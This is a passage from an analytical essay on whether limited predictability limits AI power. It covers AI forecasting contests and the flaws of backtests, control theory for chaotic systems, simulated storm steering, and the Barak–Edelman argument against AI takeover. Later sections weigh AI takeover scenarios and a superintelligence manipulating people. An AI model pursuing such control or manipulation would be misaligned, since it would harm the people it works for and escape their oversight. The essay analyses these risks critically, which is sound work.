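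The bots showed no sign of catching up with the Pros for four seasons, then almost closed the gap. The latest result doesn't establish a tie, because the interval allows for a modest lead on either side. Individual Pros also remain better than individual bots. In spring, nine of the ten Pros beat every bot, and in summer four did.

Bots have done better in the Metaculus Cup, a seasonal contest open to everyone. On 5 September 2026 an AI won it for the first time, according to Hindustan Times, and other AIs came second and fifth. Hürriyet Daily News' *Startups are betting on AI to predict the future* also reported that AI systems had taken the top two places. Jeffrey Liang, who owns the winning bot, estimates that he spent less than 150 hours and a couple of thousand dollars on it. He beat four startups that had raised more than $15 million between them.

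The Cup is weaker evidence than the contest with the Pros. Its human entrants aren't necessarily the world's best forecasters, and the points go to whoever stays closest to the truth for longest. That favours a bot that can check the news at any hour, even if it can't see further ahead than people. Telling the Future's *Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026), a newsletter post by a forecaster who works with the AI startup Preseen, compares such tournaments to exhibition matches.

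One of Preseen's developers turned $35 into $1.94 million in seven months on Kalshi, a prediction market. This was the sixth-best return in Kalshi's history, but Kalshi has had so many traders that some were bound to get lucky. A trader can also profit by reacting to news a minute before everyone else.

### How a test can flatter a forecaster

Many papers claim that an AI has matched superforecasters in backtests, which use questions that have already resolved. Backtesting is much quicker than waiting for the future, but the answers may leak to the model through its training data or through a web search that finds a page someone edited later. *AI forecasting in 2026* doesn't treat these claims as conclusive, and notes that many of the papers acknowledge problems with leaks.

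*Agentic Forecasting using Sequential Bayesian Updating of Linguistic Beliefs* describes a system that updates a set of written beliefs as it gathers evidence. On 400 past ForecastBench questions, its difficulty-adjusted Brier Index was 71.0, compared with 70.9 for superforecasters. This result is reliable only to the extent that the developers kept the system from seeing anything written after the forecast date.

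Newer models can have an advantage in backtests even when no answers leak. FutureSearch says it can't rule out such an advantage for Claude Opus 5 in its own backtests, because the model's training data is more recent than that of some rivals. That data may not include the outcomes, but it covers more of the news from the preceding months, which also helps the model search more precisely. A newer model can therefore seem to have more foresight when it is actually predicting a shorter distance past its training data.

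Live questions avoid leaks, but early results can mislead, so a fair test would wait until every deadline has passed. Suppose there are 100 questions of the form "Will this happen within a year?", and 20 of the events will happen, spread evenly through the year. Questions can resolve "yes" at any time but "no" only at the deadline, so after three months five have resolved, all of them "yes". A forecaster who said 90 percent every time then has a Brier score of 0.01, while a well-calibrated one who said 20 percent has 0.64. By the end of the year, their scores are 0.65 and 0.16.

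The most serious dispute about ForecastBench concerns the copying of market prices. The price on a prediction market implies a probability, and ForecastBench shows entrants the price for each market question from ten days before their forecasts are due. Dominus calculated the score for submitting that price unchanged. In August 2026 that score was 70.9 on the Brier Index, compared with 75.6 for the superforecasters and 76.6 for Cassi's system. Of 527 entries with enough resolved questions to test, 442 did significantly worse than the price they had seen. After a correction for the number of tests, none did significantly better, and only Cassi's system and the superforecasters came close to doing so.

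Ordinary models forecast much better when they are given the market price. ForecastBench's own baseline models scored 51.5 without it, barely better than forecasting 50 percent every time, and 68.1 with it. Copying the price exactly would have scored even higher. The superforecasters also saw and used the prices, so comparing them with the AI systems isn't obviously unfair. But most of the foresight in a typical entry's market score seems to come from the people who set the price.

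Even the published scores need careful interpretation. Good Judgment's *What ForecastBench Doesn’t Measure (Yet)* reported scores on market questions of 80.3 for the superforecasters and 75.8 for the nearest AI in April 2026. Four months later, the superforecasters' score was 75.6, although they hadn't made any new forecasts. Dominus explains that the index depends on the difficulty of the whole pool of questions, which had increased.

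### Does accuracy keep up with computing?

If Guinn is right, multiplying computing by a given factor should improve forecasts by about the same small amount each time. Early evidence supported this. *ForecastBench* found in 2024 that models' Brier scores, which are lower for better forecasts, fell roughly in a straight line against the logarithm of training computing. The paper had estimates of training computing for only a small number of models, so the line was a loose fit.

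The later figures plot accuracy against time. In October 2025 the Forecasting Research Institute reported that the best models' Brier scores were improving by about 0.016 a year, and projected that they would match superforecasters in late 2026 if the trend stayed linear. Genewein and colleagues' estimate of computing growth works out to very roughly a tenfold increase a year, so scores also improve by very roughly 0.016 for each tenfold increase in computing. At that rate, closing the remaining gap of 0.020 would take about 18 times as much computing.

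The score can't keep falling at a constant rate. At 0.016 a year, GPT-4.5's score of 0.101 would reach zero in a little over six years, but some error is irreducible. Nobody knows how much. If several more generations of AI match the best people's accuracy but don't exceed it, Guinn will have a good argument that both are close to the limit. If they become much more accurate, then much of what looked like the unpredictability of human affairs was human error. The change in the bots' score between spring and summer 2026 was far too small and uncertain to favour either conclusion.

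Over shorter periods, a newer model isn't reliably a better forecaster. In spring 2026, Metaculus gave dozens of models the same simple prompt. In a contest among these bots, GPT-5.1 averaged 11.3 points per question, its successor GPT-5.2 averaged 8.6, and the older o3 averaged 8.5. Each figure has a margin of error of three or four points, so the order may be due to chance.

More thinking time probably helps a little. GPT-5.2 averaged 8.6 points with its high reasoning setting and 6.5 without it, and Claude 4.5 Sonnet averaged 8.9 and 6.2, respectively. These differences also lie within the margin of error. Two settings per model are too few to show whether the gains grow in proportion to thinking time or to its logarithm.

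Using the extra computing to make more forecasts has quickly diminishing returns. Against the Pros in spring, the best single bot scored −4.5 and teams of two to ten bots scored around −2. Larger teams did worse because they included weaker bots. In summer, a team of all 274 bots scored −12.1, according to Wilson, while the top ten alone scored −0.26.

Scaffolding matters too, although nobody has measured its effect cleanly. Metaculus' *FutureEval Forecasting Bot Maker Survey* of 39 developers found that the choice of scaffold made a much larger difference once everyone was using leading models. But Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda* puts ordinary models only about six months behind specialised systems. If so, the next model or two would bring the same improvement as a clever scaffold.

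The cost of a forecast has changed much more than its accuracy. Hindustan Times reports that a forecast from human superforecasters can cost more than $10,000 and take a week, while FutureSearch charges a few dollars and takes ten minutes. A government that could once afford forecasts on ten questions could now afford them on thousands, but it would not see further ahead on any of them.

### Turning accuracy into lead time

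All these contests measure how accurate a forecaster is at a given lead time, the time between the forecast and the event. Guinn's claim is about how much further ahead a forecaster could look without becoming less accurate. To convert a gain in accuracy into a gain in lead time, we need to know how quickly forecasts get worse as the lead time grows.

The Brier scores in this table are invented to illustrate the conversion. In both cases, the AI's score is 0.02 better than people's at every lead time. People's scores worsen by 0.02 each time the lead time doubles in the first case, and for every extra 30 days in the second.

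| Days ahead | People, slow decline | AI, slow decline | People, fast decline | AI, fast decline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 0.10 | 0.08 | 0.10 | 0.08 |
| 60 | 0.12 | 0.10 | 0.12 | 0.10 |
| 120 | 0.14 | 0.12 | 0.16 | 0.14 |
| 240 | 0.16 | 0.14 | 0.24 | 0.22 |

With the slow decline, the AI can always forecast twice as far ahead as people with the same accuracy, so its 240-day forecasts are as good as people's 120-day forecasts. With the fast decline, it can always forecast 30 days further ahead, so its 240-day forecasts only match people's 210-day forecasts. By 240 days, neither is much better than forecasting 50 percent every time. The same gain in accuracy can therefore add 30 days to how far ahead the AI can forecast or double it, depending on the subject.

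Where accuracy hardly declines with time, a small improvement in accuracy can let someone forecast decades further ahead. Tetlock's specialists in nuclear proliferation were better at predicting which countries would get the bomb 25 years ahead than non-specialists were at five years. On shorter-range questions about world events, superforecasters' threefold advantage in lead time becomes fivefold when measured by how well they distinguished what would happen from what wouldn't. A 2015 study by Barbara Mellers and colleagues found that they could do this as reliably at 300 days as ordinary forecasters could at 60.

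By that measure, an AI that matched superforecasters at every lead time would also forecast about five times as far ahead as ordinary forecasters, and no further than superforecasters. More capable AI systems have so far overtaken most people at forecasting, but nobody has shown that they can forecast further ahead than the best human forecasters.

The published scores don't allow a more exact conversion, because they pool questions with different lead times. But ForecastBench collects forecasts of each dataset question at up to eight future dates, so researchers could eventually plot how quickly each system's accuracy declines as lead time increases.

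### Forecasts years ahead

Longer forecasts are hard to test mainly because they take years to resolve. ForecastBench collected its first predictions in July 2024, so no three-year forecast from it can be scored before July 2027. The Metaculus contests cover only forecasts a few months ahead. Astral Codex Ten treats long-range AI forecasting as an open question, and notes that the one good study of 25-year forecasts tested only people. Yann Riviere, a forecaster at the AI company Mantic, thinks human judgement still has an advantage over AI in forecasting years ahead, but he is guessing from experience.

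Success at four months may not carry over to longer forecasts. The method that usually wins starts from how often something has happened and adjusts slightly for present circumstances. This works well while the world stays much the same, which is less likely over ten years. It has already failed on one fast-changing subject, AI itself. Astral Codex Ten says that the top human and AI forecasters have underestimated AI progress every year. In the summer of 2026, for example, they gave AI only a 5 percent chance of solving one of the Millennium Problems, a famous set of unsolved mathematics problems, by the end of the year. Defenders reply that these underestimates may come from a single mistake repeated across many related questions.

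AI systems have also been worse at conditional forecasts, such as how a change in vaccination policy would affect deaths. Planners need these forecasts most because they have to compare the results of different choices. When the Forecasting Research Institute tested AI systems in about 2025, they did significantly worse on these forecasts than on ordinary questions. The experts Astral Codex Ten consulted in late 2026 thought the systems were still behind top superforecasters.

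The institute's researchers are now using Freeciv, a free version of the strategy game *Civilization*, to study this. They can load the same saved game many times, change one decision and see the full range of outcomes. They could also use it to find the true chance of an event, which would let them separate reducible from irreducible error. But a game is much simpler than the world, so an AI's results there may be weak evidence of how far ahead it can forecast real events.

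Another way to avoid waiting decades is to train a model only on text written before them. In *Introducing talkie*, Levine, Duvenaud and Radford (2026) did this with text from before 1931. They then measured how much probability the model gave to the words in nearly 5,000 short descriptions of historical events from the *New York Times*. The probability fell for events after 1930, especially those of the 1950s and 1960s, and then levelled off.

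This may mean that the model could predict something about the next couple of decades and almost nothing after that. But the measure reflects vocabulary as well as foresight. For a model with a 1930 cutoff, a sentence about a television broadcast would score as surprising even if the model had predicted the event itself. The model is also fairly small, with 13 billion parameters. Levine and colleagues plan to train larger ones and measure how forecasting improves with size and how quickly it worsens for more distant events.

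## Can a reasoner steer what it cannot predict?

A short forecast horizon matters most to someone who has to commit to a whole plan in advance. Suppose a sailor is sailing to a harbour ten hours away. If she had to set the rudder once and leave it alone, she would need to foresee every gust and current on the way. In practice she checks and corrects her heading every few seconds, so she only needs to foresee what the boat will do before her next correction. Engineers call this repeated measurement and correction feedback control.

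Guinn assumes in his chaos calculations that an agent measures the system once and makes no corrections afterwards. His conclusion about controlling the future would follow for such an agent. But an agent that keeps measuring and correcting may be able to keep a system on course long after any forecast of it would have failed.

### Holding Guinn's map still

Guinn's own map, which squares x and subtracts 1.9 at every step, is a good test case. If x starts exactly at the map's fixed point, about −0.9663, it stays there, because its square is 0.9337 and 0.9337 − 1.9 = −0.9663. But this point is unstable. Near it, each step multiplies any deviation by about −1.93 (twice −0.966), so the deviation nearly doubles and changes sides. If x starts 0.01 too high, it is 0.019 too low after one step, 0.038 too high after two, and more than half a unit away after six.

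Now suppose a controller can measure x to within 0.001 at every step and can slightly alter the 1.9. If she finds x a small distance d above the resting point, she knows the next value will be about 1.93d too low, so for that step she subtracts 1.93d less than the usual 1.9. With a perfect measurement, this would remove almost all of the deviation. Since her measurement can be off by 0.001, a deviation of up to 1.93 × 0.001, or about 0.002, remains. The same happens at every later step for as long as she keeps correcting. Once x has settled, she never has to change the 1.9 by more than about 0.006.

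Guinn could predict only about 49 steps from a single measurement accurate to ten digits. The controller's measurements are accurate to only three, yet she knows to within 0.002 where x will be at the millionth step. She can't say what x would have done if she had left it alone, but she doesn't need to know that to control it.

She doesn't need a very good model either. Suppose she underestimates the growth factor and nudges by 1.5 times the measured deviation instead of 1.93 times. Each nudge then removes only part of the deviation, but the next removes more, and x still stays within 0.003 of the resting point. With perfect measurements, any multiple between about 0.93 and 2.93 would eventually eliminate a small deviation. An error of that size in a forecaster's model would ruin the forecast within a few steps.

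The controller needs frequent measurements. The table shows what happens if she measures, nudges once and then leaves the map alone for several steps before measuring again.

| Steps between measurements | Growth of an error in that time | Accuracy she needs to stay within 0.002 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.93 times | 0.001 |
| 2 | 3.7 times | 0.0005 |
| 5 | 27 times | 0.00007 |
| 10 | 727 times | 0.000003 |
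| 20 | 528,000 times | 0.000000004 |

Guinn's law still applies between measurements. Each extra digit of accuracy lets the reasoner go only three or four more steps without measuring. But it can avoid needing that extra accuracy by measuring more often.

### The least information that will do

Control theorists have worked out exactly how little a controller can get away with knowing. Minero, Franceschetti and colleagues (2009), in *Data Rate Theorem for Stabilization Over Time-Varying Feedback Channels*, explain the reasoning for a system that multiplies errors by a at every step. Between corrections, the controller's uncertainty about the system grows by a factor of a. A message of R bits can distinguish 2^R cases, so it can shrink her uncertainty by a factor of 2^R at most. She can keep up only if 2^R is greater than a, which means that she needs

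R > log₂ a bits per step.

Nair, Evans and colleagues proved in *Feedback Data Rates for Nonlinear Systems* that the same rule holds for a large class of systems like Guinn's map, where a is the growth factor at the resting point. They also proved that any higher rate is enough if nothing disturbs the system and the controller's pushes are strong enough. For Guinn's map, log₂ 1.93 is about 0.95, so the controller needs slightly less than one yes-or-no answer per step.

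One answer is enough because it halves the range where x could be. Suppose she knows that x lies within a certain distance of the resting point, and a sensor shows only whether it is above or below. The next step stretches the halved range by a factor of 1.93, which leaves it slightly narrower than before. *Exact minimum number of bits to stabilize a linear system* (Kostina, Peres and colleagues, 2018) gives a formula for the error when something also jolts the system by up to B at every step. The error settles to at most B/(1 − a/2), which is about 30 times B when a = 1.93. Jolts of up to 0.0001 would leave x within about 0.003 of the resting point.

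Kostina and colleagues' controller can also handle rare jolts of any size. Every so often, the sensor uses its one bit to report whether x is still in the expected range. If x is outside that range, the controller stops pushing and searches wider and wider ranges until it finds x.

The controller needs at least as much information as a forecaster. Over 49 steps, 0.95 bits per step adds up to 47 bits, or about 14 decimal digits, which is more than the ten in Guinn's measurement. But the controller can collect her digits with a crude instrument as she goes, while a forecaster needs all of hers at the start, from an instrument that can resolve an atom. Taking a thousand crude measurements is much easier than building an instrument that is exponentially more accurate.

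The theorem also sets a limit that applies to any controller, however intelligent. A controller who received only one yes-or-no answer every two steps would lose control of Guinn's map. Interruptions are dangerous too, because errors grow exponentially until measurements resume. In the simplest case that Minero and colleagues consider, each measurement either arrives in full or is lost at random. With a growth factor of 1.93, the average squared error stays bounded only if fewer than about 27 percent of the measurements are lost.

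### Small pushes and large choices

*The Control of Dynamical Systems* (Dubé and Després, 1999) traces a long disagreement over whether anyone could control chaos. Around 1950 the mathematician John von Neumann said, "All stable processes, we shall predict. All unstable processes, we shall control." The physicist Freeman Dyson replied in a 1985 lecture that a chaotic motion is generally neither predictable nor controllable, because a small push only turns it into another chaotic motion.

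Five years later, Ott, Grebogi and Yorke (1990), in *Controlling Chaos*, showed how to do what von Neumann had imagined. They started from the fact that a chaotic system typically contains infinitely many unstable cycles, which are patterns it would repeat forever if nothing disturbed it. Guinn's map, for example, could alternate between 0.572 and −1.572 indefinitely. Their method works like this:

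1. Record the system for a while. The controller doesn't need its equations, because a long series of measurements of a single quantity is usually enough.
2. Find some of the short cycles in the record and choose the most useful one.
3. Estimate how fast deviations from that cycle grow, and how the cycle shifts when some adjustable setting changes.
4. Wait for the system to wander close to the cycle by itself.
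5. Each time it comes round, change the setting slightly so that it lands on a path leading into the cycle.

In a system with several variables, deviations usually grow in some directions and shrink in others. Dubé and Després compare controlling such a system to bringing a ball bearing to rest on a saddle. The controller only has to stop the ball from rolling off the sides, because the ball will settle between the front and back on its own.

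Controlling a system with small adjustments can require a long wait. If the controller of Guinn's map could change the 1.9 by no more than 0.01, she could start controlling x only when it came within about 0.005 of the resting point. Since x wanders over a range about 3.6 wide, this would take a few hundred steps on average, and roughly twice as long if she halved the permitted change. Noise can also knock the system out of its cycle, forcing her to wait for it to return. In simulations by Ott and colleagues, these escapes became less frequent as the noise decreased.

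Ott and colleagues point out that chaos can be a great advantage to a controller. Small adjustments to a system with one steady cycle change its behaviour only slightly, but in a chaotic system they let the controller choose among many cycles and switch between them without rebuilding anything. According to Dubé and Després, experiments soon confirmed that the method works on real systems. *Control of chaos in the vicinity of the Earth–Moon L5 Lagrangian point* (2015) proposes using chaos control to keep a spacecraft in orbit near a point where the gravity of the Earth and the Moon balances its motion.

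Small pushes can hold a system only where it could have stayed without them, which limits the choice. To hold x at −0.9 instead of −0.966, the controller would have to lower the 1.9 to 1.71 and keep it there.

The controller can avoid much of the waiting by using the butterfly effect. *Using chaos to direct trajectories to targets* (1990) describes how one small, well-chosen push can quickly send a chaotic system to a desired state. In Guinn's map, errors grow by about 74 percent per step on average, and so do the effects of a push. A push of one millionth therefore makes a large difference after about 25 steps, and the controller can select among very different outcomes by adjusting its exact size. Shinbrot, Ditto and colleagues (1992) first demonstrated this in an experiment, in *Using the sensitive dependence of chaos (the "butterfly effect") to direct trajectories*. Kostelich, Grebogi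 and colleagues (1993) extended the method to a mechanical system with four variables. In simulations of a rotor of this kind, steering brought the system to its target in as few as 12 steps on average, compared with 10,000 or more without steering.

To choose the right push, the controller has to forecast those 25 steps, and her measurement error has to be smaller than the push. A commenter on Heninger and Johnson's post objected on these grounds that no agent can control a system beyond its ability to predict it. This is true for a single push, but with feedback she only has to predict as far as her next push, and she can make as many pushes as she likes.

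### Steering simulated weather

Weather is a harder test because it has far more variables and no convenient control to adjust. In *Control simulation experiment with Lorenz's butterfly attractor*, Miyoshi and Sun (2022) began with the three-variable Lorenz equations, whose solution traces a butterfly-shaped path when plotted. The path circles in one wing, then switches to the other at irregular times.

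Miyoshi and Sun wanted to keep the model in one wing. They treated one run of the model as "nature" and gave the controller only noisy measurements of that run. Every eight time steps, the controller made three forecasts from slightly different starting points. If any forecast switched wings, the controller compared it with one that stayed and used the difference to choose a series of tiny nudges.

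The controller looked only about four circuits ahead, but it kept the path in one wing for more than 100 circuits in 39 out of 40 trials. Each nudge was less than 4 percent of the typical measurement error. Nudges less than half that size worked in only 2 trials, and nudges ten times larger worked in 21. Randomly chosen nudges did not work.

The controller still needed some foresight, and it rarely succeeded when it looked less than about two and a half circuits ahead, roughly the time the path takes to switch wings. *Ensemble Kalman filter meets model predictive control in chaotic systems* (2024) reports that a different controller of the same model needed larger nudges when its forecasts were shorter. So a controller can make up for poor foresight with more force, if more is available, and Guinn's limit on foresight then limits how gently it can steer.

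Sun, Miyoshi and Richard (2023), in *Control simulation experiments of extreme events with the Lorenz-96 model*, also used small nudges to avoid extremes in a larger model that the controller could only partly observe. *Regime identification and control of extremes in the non-autonomous Lorenz model* (2025) suggests that such methods might one day divert real storms, an idea it calls "Weather Jiu-Jitsu". But it acknowledges that its model doesn't represent any physical way to do this, such as cloud seeding or heating the air with lasers.

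People have already tried to weaken real storms. In September 1961, an aircraft seeded the wall of cloud around the eye of Hurricane Esther with silver iodide, and a second aircraft recorded weaker winds there afterwards. The United States then ran Project Stormfury from 1962 to 1981 without establishing that the seeding worked. *Guided Diffusion Sampling for Precipitation Forecast Interventions* (2026) describes a newer Japanese programme that is looking for ways to make heavy rainfall less intense by 2050. It notes that conventional weather models take so much computing that researchers can't try out many interventions, and proposes using neural networks instead. More computing would help even if it didn't extend the forecast, because a planner could test more interventions.

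*Data-driven Exploration of Tropical Cyclone's Controllability* (Sawada, Minamide and colleagues, 2025) reports the most realistic of these experiments. It simulated a tropical cyclone on a 5-kilometre grid and let a controller intervene once an hour for three days, using a forecast just one hour ahead each time. The controller could only remove water vapour from the lowest layer of air, within 500 kilometres of the eye. It learned to dry the air about 250 kilometres from the centre, which deprived the storm's tallest clouds of heat and substantially reduced its strongest winds.

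Earlier researchers had estimated that weakening a cyclone by cooling the ocean would require treating around 100,000 square kilometres. Sawada and colleagues' controller could do it by treating less than 1,000 square kilometres at a time, because it moved its target every hour. It failed when they restricted it to the very smallest interventions.

Drying the air over even the smaller area would take enormous effort. The controller removed about half a gram of water vapour from each kilogram of air in the lowest 500 metres, which comes to nearly 300,000 tonnes of water over 1,000 square kilometres. Sawada and colleagues say this corresponds to cutting evaporation from the sea surface by 25 to 50 percent. Some chemical films can reduce evaporation by up to half under ideal conditions, but nobody knows how well they would work on a stormy ocean or what harm they might do there.

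The simulation also made control easier than it would be in reality. The controller had hourly measurements of wind, temperature and humidity from points about 10 kilometres apart, and it used the same model that produced the simulated storm, so it had no model error. Sawada and colleagues tested only one storm and don't claim that anyone could control a real one. But their work suggests that weak pushes and a lack of measurements may be bigger obstacles to controlling cyclones than the two-week forecast limit.

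### Doing without the forecast

Often the easiest way to deal with an unpredictable system is to replace it with a predictable one. A grower who heats a greenhouse doesn't need to know next month's temperature outside. A double pendulum, one of Guinn's chaotic systems, will stand upright if its pivot vibrates fast enough. Ott and colleagues mention this kind of redesign as the alternative to their own method, and call it large and possibly costly. It may still be worth the money, because after the redesign nobody has to time every push correctly.

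A reasoner can also avoid the unpredictable parts of a system. In his pinball post for AI Impacts, Heninger describes how professional players do this. They catch the ball with the flippers, then aim it at a ramp that scores many points and returns it to the flippers. They can repeat this as long as they aim accurately. Some of these ramps release extra balls after a few uses, and Heninger guesses that designers added this to make the game chaotic again.

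A planner can also choose something that works reasonably well whatever happens. Suppose a festival earns $100,000 outdoors if the day is dry and nothing if it rains, and the chance of rain is 30 percent. Holding it outdoors earns $70,000 on average, while a hall would earn $80,000 in any weather. An organiser with a perfect forecast could pick the better venue each time and would average $94,000. An organiser with no forecast could book the hall and earn 85 percent of that.

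Commenters on Heninger and Johnson's post made much the same point. One said that people have always responded to the weather partly by learning to handle whatever it does. Another imagined an AI system that only answers questions, and said that people would ask it for plans to solve their problems, not for predictions of unpredictable things, and that it would come up with plans that don't rely on such predictions.

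This is a good answer to the claim that planning requires long forecasts, but it doesn't show that a suitable plan always exists. The festival organiser, for example, needed a hall. More intelligence might help her think of one or build it cheaply, but that wouldn't show up in any measure of how far ahead she can predict.

### When feedback is slow or the system pushes back

Most human affairs are harder to steer than Guinn's map. A central bank learns about inflation weeks after prices have changed, and a change in interest rates can take a year or more to have its full effect. By then the economy may need a different correction. In the worked example, a delay of ten steps made the controller's measurements almost useless, and a cleverer controller with equally accurate measurements would have done no better. Some decisions, such as starting a war, allow no correction at all. A planner who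 gets only one attempt needs the long forecast, like the sailor with the fixed rudder.

Steering also has side effects. Miyoshi and Sun warn that even in their three-variable model, the wing that suits one purpose may be bad for another. They want agreement on the social, ethical and legal questions before anyone tries to steer real weather.

Unlike the map, people often care where they end up. One commenter on Heninger and Johnson's post described chaotic systems as "steerable", because with good enough knowledge even a very weak influence can control them. Another replied that this changes if someone else is also steering. An opponent who measures and corrects more often can cancel a push from someone much more intelligent. She can also base some of her decisions on random numbers that nobody else can see or influence, which makes her hard to predict, however intelligent the predictor is.

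Heninger and Johnson argue that if parts of human behaviour are inherently unpredictable, a superintelligence would find it harder to gain precise, long-term control over a person. This would give people some protection, but it depends on their noticing the steering and having enough power to resist it. A commenter objected that people are easy to manipulate, and that human manipulators already do it without that precision. Another found the argument mildly reassuring, because if chaos in the brain meant that a manipulator had to keep intervening, a retreat in the countryside might be enough to clear someone's mind of its influence. But the retreat would work only because it stopped the manipulator from observing and influencing the person, and someone who talks to it every day lets it do both.

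## Does limited foresight mean a limited advantage?

Guinn's last step is to infer modest power from modest foresight. He thinks a machine that can see only slightly further ahead than its makers is unlikely to outwit them. The computer scientists Barak and Edelman made this argument more carefully in 2022, in *AI will change the world, but won’t take it over*.

### The AI engineer and the AI chief executive

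Barak and Edelman argue against what they call the "loss of control" scenario, in which an AI system with long-term goals of its own becomes so powerful that it destroys much or all of humanity. They expect AI to overtake people in software engineering, hacking, marketing and at least parts of science, and they accept for the sake of argument that someone could build a system that plans over years. But they doubt that such a system would beat people who had AI of their own.

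They sort work by whether anyone can judge it on its own merits. Engineers can test a bridge design before anyone drives over the bridge, but nobody can assess a ten-year company strategy with confidence until the company has carried it out. Barak and Edelman call the first kind of goal short-term and the second long-term. Their argument then goes as follows:

1. Uncertainty grows with the time span until even the most sophisticated forecaster does no better than someone using simple rules of thumb.
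2. Extra information-processing ability therefore helps an engineer a lot and a long-range strategist only a little.
3. People will have short-term AI too, so an AI with long-term goals would have to defeat people who are using AI engineers and advisers.
4. Its only remaining advantage would be better long-range strategy, which is where extra ability helps least.

Barak and Edelman illustrate this with two firms. A human runs the first, and her AI adviser must explain each proposal in terms she can check, for example that selling a product at a loss will gain market share. An AI runs the second, and its strategy is like a queen sacrifice in chess that makes sense only to someone who has worked through a huge number of possible later moves. The board would have to trust it blindly. They think the real world is too unpredictable for such strategies to be worth much.

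Barak and Edelman are probably right about the queen sacrifice, but an AI chief executive wouldn't have to run a firm that way. It could make ordinary decisions, look at the sales figures every morning and change course when something went wrong, as human executives do. It would beat a human-run firm if its ordinary decisions were better or quicker. They do consider an AI with a superhuman "gut feeling" for business, but reply that nothing in deep learning's successes up to then supported the idea.

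### The test scores of Swedish leaders

Their evidence about people comes from the Swedish army, which gave young men a cognitive test when they enlisted. Ernesto Dal Bó and colleagues matched the scores to the men's later careers. Barak and Edelman reproduce these averages, among others:

| Occupation | Average score | Standard deviations above the mean | Yearly earnings (kronor) |
|---|---|---|---|
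| Chief executives, 10–24 employees | 5.8 | 0.4 | 675,000 |
| Chief executives, 25–249 employees | 6.2 | 0.6 | 1,046,000 |
| Mayors | 6.2 | 0.6 | 679,000 |
| Members of parliament | 6.4 | 0.7 | 802,000 |
| Chief executives, 250 or more employees | 6.7 | 0.85 | 1,926,000 |
| Lawyers and judges | 6.8 | 0.9 | 568,000 |
| Economists | 7.0 | 1.0 | 530,000 |
| Doctors | 7.4 | 1.2 | 640,000 |

The leaders scored lower than the professionals but earned more. Barak and Edelman argue that if fast information processing were the key to leadership, leaders would come from the top 0.1 percent of scorers, about three standard deviations above the mean. They acknowledge that companies might do better with cleverer executives, but they find this implausible given how much companies pay their executives.

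The same table contains evidence against Barak and Edelman's reading. Chief executives' average score rises with firm size, and the heads of the largest firms score almost as high as lawyers. Running a large firm presumably means planning for more people and further ahead, so by their account the scores should matter less at large firms.

They also decided for themselves which jobs have long horizons. A reader commented on their blog that scientists can follow a programme for decades, as when Grigori Perelman completed Richard Hamilton's plan for proving the Poincaré conjecture. The reader added that many executives and politicians think mainly about the next quarter or election.

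AI Impacts' *AI Safety Arguments Affected by Chaos* (2023) explains the scores differently, suggesting that people may have to trade off intelligence against other traits a chief executive needs, such as charisma. Even without a trade-off, needing several talents at once would produce similar scores. Suppose success depends equally on ten unrelated traits, and boards pick from the top 1% of people by their combined total. These people would average only about 0.84 standard deviations above the mean on each trait, nearly the figure for the heads of large firms. But in this example intelligence matters as much as every other trait, and a candidate with far more of it would easily beat the others.

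The Swedish data are reasonable evidence that high test scores aren't enough to make someone a leader. They are weak evidence about what a much greater increase in ability would do, because all the scores come from people, and no chief executive in the sample could read every email in the company in a few hours.

### How much room is there above people?

AI Impacts, the research group for which Heninger wrote about pinball, calls the gap between human skill and the best possible skill "headroom", and illustrates it with three games. Tic-tac-toe has no headroom, because almost everyone learns as a child to force a draw. Chess has plenty, and computers have played better than the best humans since 1997. Pinball has little, because the ball's path soon becomes unpredictable, although a superintelligence could still react faster than people.

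AI Impacts doubts that most of the skills that matter are like tic-tac-toe or pinball. If they were, people with good AI tools would have little to fear. It argues that many things people do badly don't seem inherently unpredictable, and that intelligence gives some advantage even where there is chaos. When exact forecasts fail, it is still hard to find the best rules of thumb and work out when to use them. AI Impacts concludes that Barak and Edelman give a reason to expect a smaller advantage than one might think, but not an advantage close to zero.

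Sotala reached a similar view after reviewing research on human expertise. He was responding to the machine-learning researcher Neil Lawrence, who wrote in 2016 that our limited ability to predict "places a fundamental limit on our ability to make intelligent decisions". Sotala agrees that prediction has limits but sees no reason to think people are close to them. The psychologist Gary Klein found that experts who simulate a situation in their heads usually handle only about three causes and six steps. One professor predicted fairly accurately how Poland's economy would respond to the switch from socialism to a market economy, using just inflation, unemployment and the exchange rate. His main mistake was believing the government's promise to close unproductive plants ruthlessly. Less expert forecasters considered only two variables and mostly relied on their political views.

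Sotala thinks an AI with a larger working memory could track many more causes at once and correct its model whenever a forecast failed. This is plausible, but one good forecast about Poland doesn't show that a fourth or fortieth variable would help as much as the third. Sotala is cautious about this too. In the summary of his 2016 draft, he claimed that the limits of prediction hardly restrict what AI could do in practice. In the revised summary, he claims only that AI "could still substantially improve on human intelligence", and he says the size of its predictive edge is unclear.

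He also draws on a 2009 paper in which Klein and the psychologist Daniel Kahneman tried to settle when people should trust expert intuition. They argued that experts have almost nothing to go on when making long-term political forecasts. But they thought people could develop skill in poker and warfare, despite the great uncertainty in both, because the best moves reliably improve the chances of success. A poker professional can win money from a beginner without being any better at predicting the next card.

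Other critics object that arguments from chaos would also imply that humans could never have gained so much power over other animals, since people face the same storms, markets and rivals that a superintelligence would. This refutes the claim that unpredictability stops any reasoner from gaining much power, but Guinn can reply that the returns to intelligence run out somewhere above the human level. He would then have to show that people have already found most of the regularities worth finding, without also implying that human science is nearly finished.

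Barak and Edelman's own figures make it hard to believe that limited foresight means a limited advantage. They write that the scientific revolution led to a 10,000-fold increase in the scale of the economy, while people's brains stayed about the same. They take this as evidence that shared knowledge matters more than individual brilliance, which seems right. It also shows how much power people can gain without much more foresight, since weather forecasts today are useful for only about ten days. *The Problem*, an essay on the dangers of AI, asserts that capabilities have no ceiling at the human level. That is true of arithmetic and chess, but we can't infer from this how high the ceiling is for governing a country.

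### A slight edge, many times over

The value of a small advantage also depends on how often someone can use it. In *Limits of the Technological Singularity*, Guinn estimates that a 5 percent edge wins 60 to 70 percent of chess games. That edge amounts to two better moves in a 40-move game, as long as the player never makes a worse one. Guinn adds that a machine able to predict share prices five seconds before its rivals could dominate trading, and that clients would prefer an accountant who finds 3 percent more tax savings. He means these as warnings about jobs, but they are also examples of slightly better foresight producing a large advantage.

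In a contest, a forecaster only has to see further than her opponent. In June 1944, Allied meteorologists expected a brief improvement in the weather over the English Channel, while German meteorologists mostly expected the storms to continue. The Allies landed in Normandy on 6 June, when several German commanders were away from their posts. The Allied forecast covered only the next day or two. It depended on Atlantic observations that the Germans lacked, so better data explains at least part of the difference.

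The table shows the chance of winning most of a series of independent contests if the chance of winning each one stays the same.

| Chance of winning one contest | Most of 11 | Most of 101 | Most of 1,001 |
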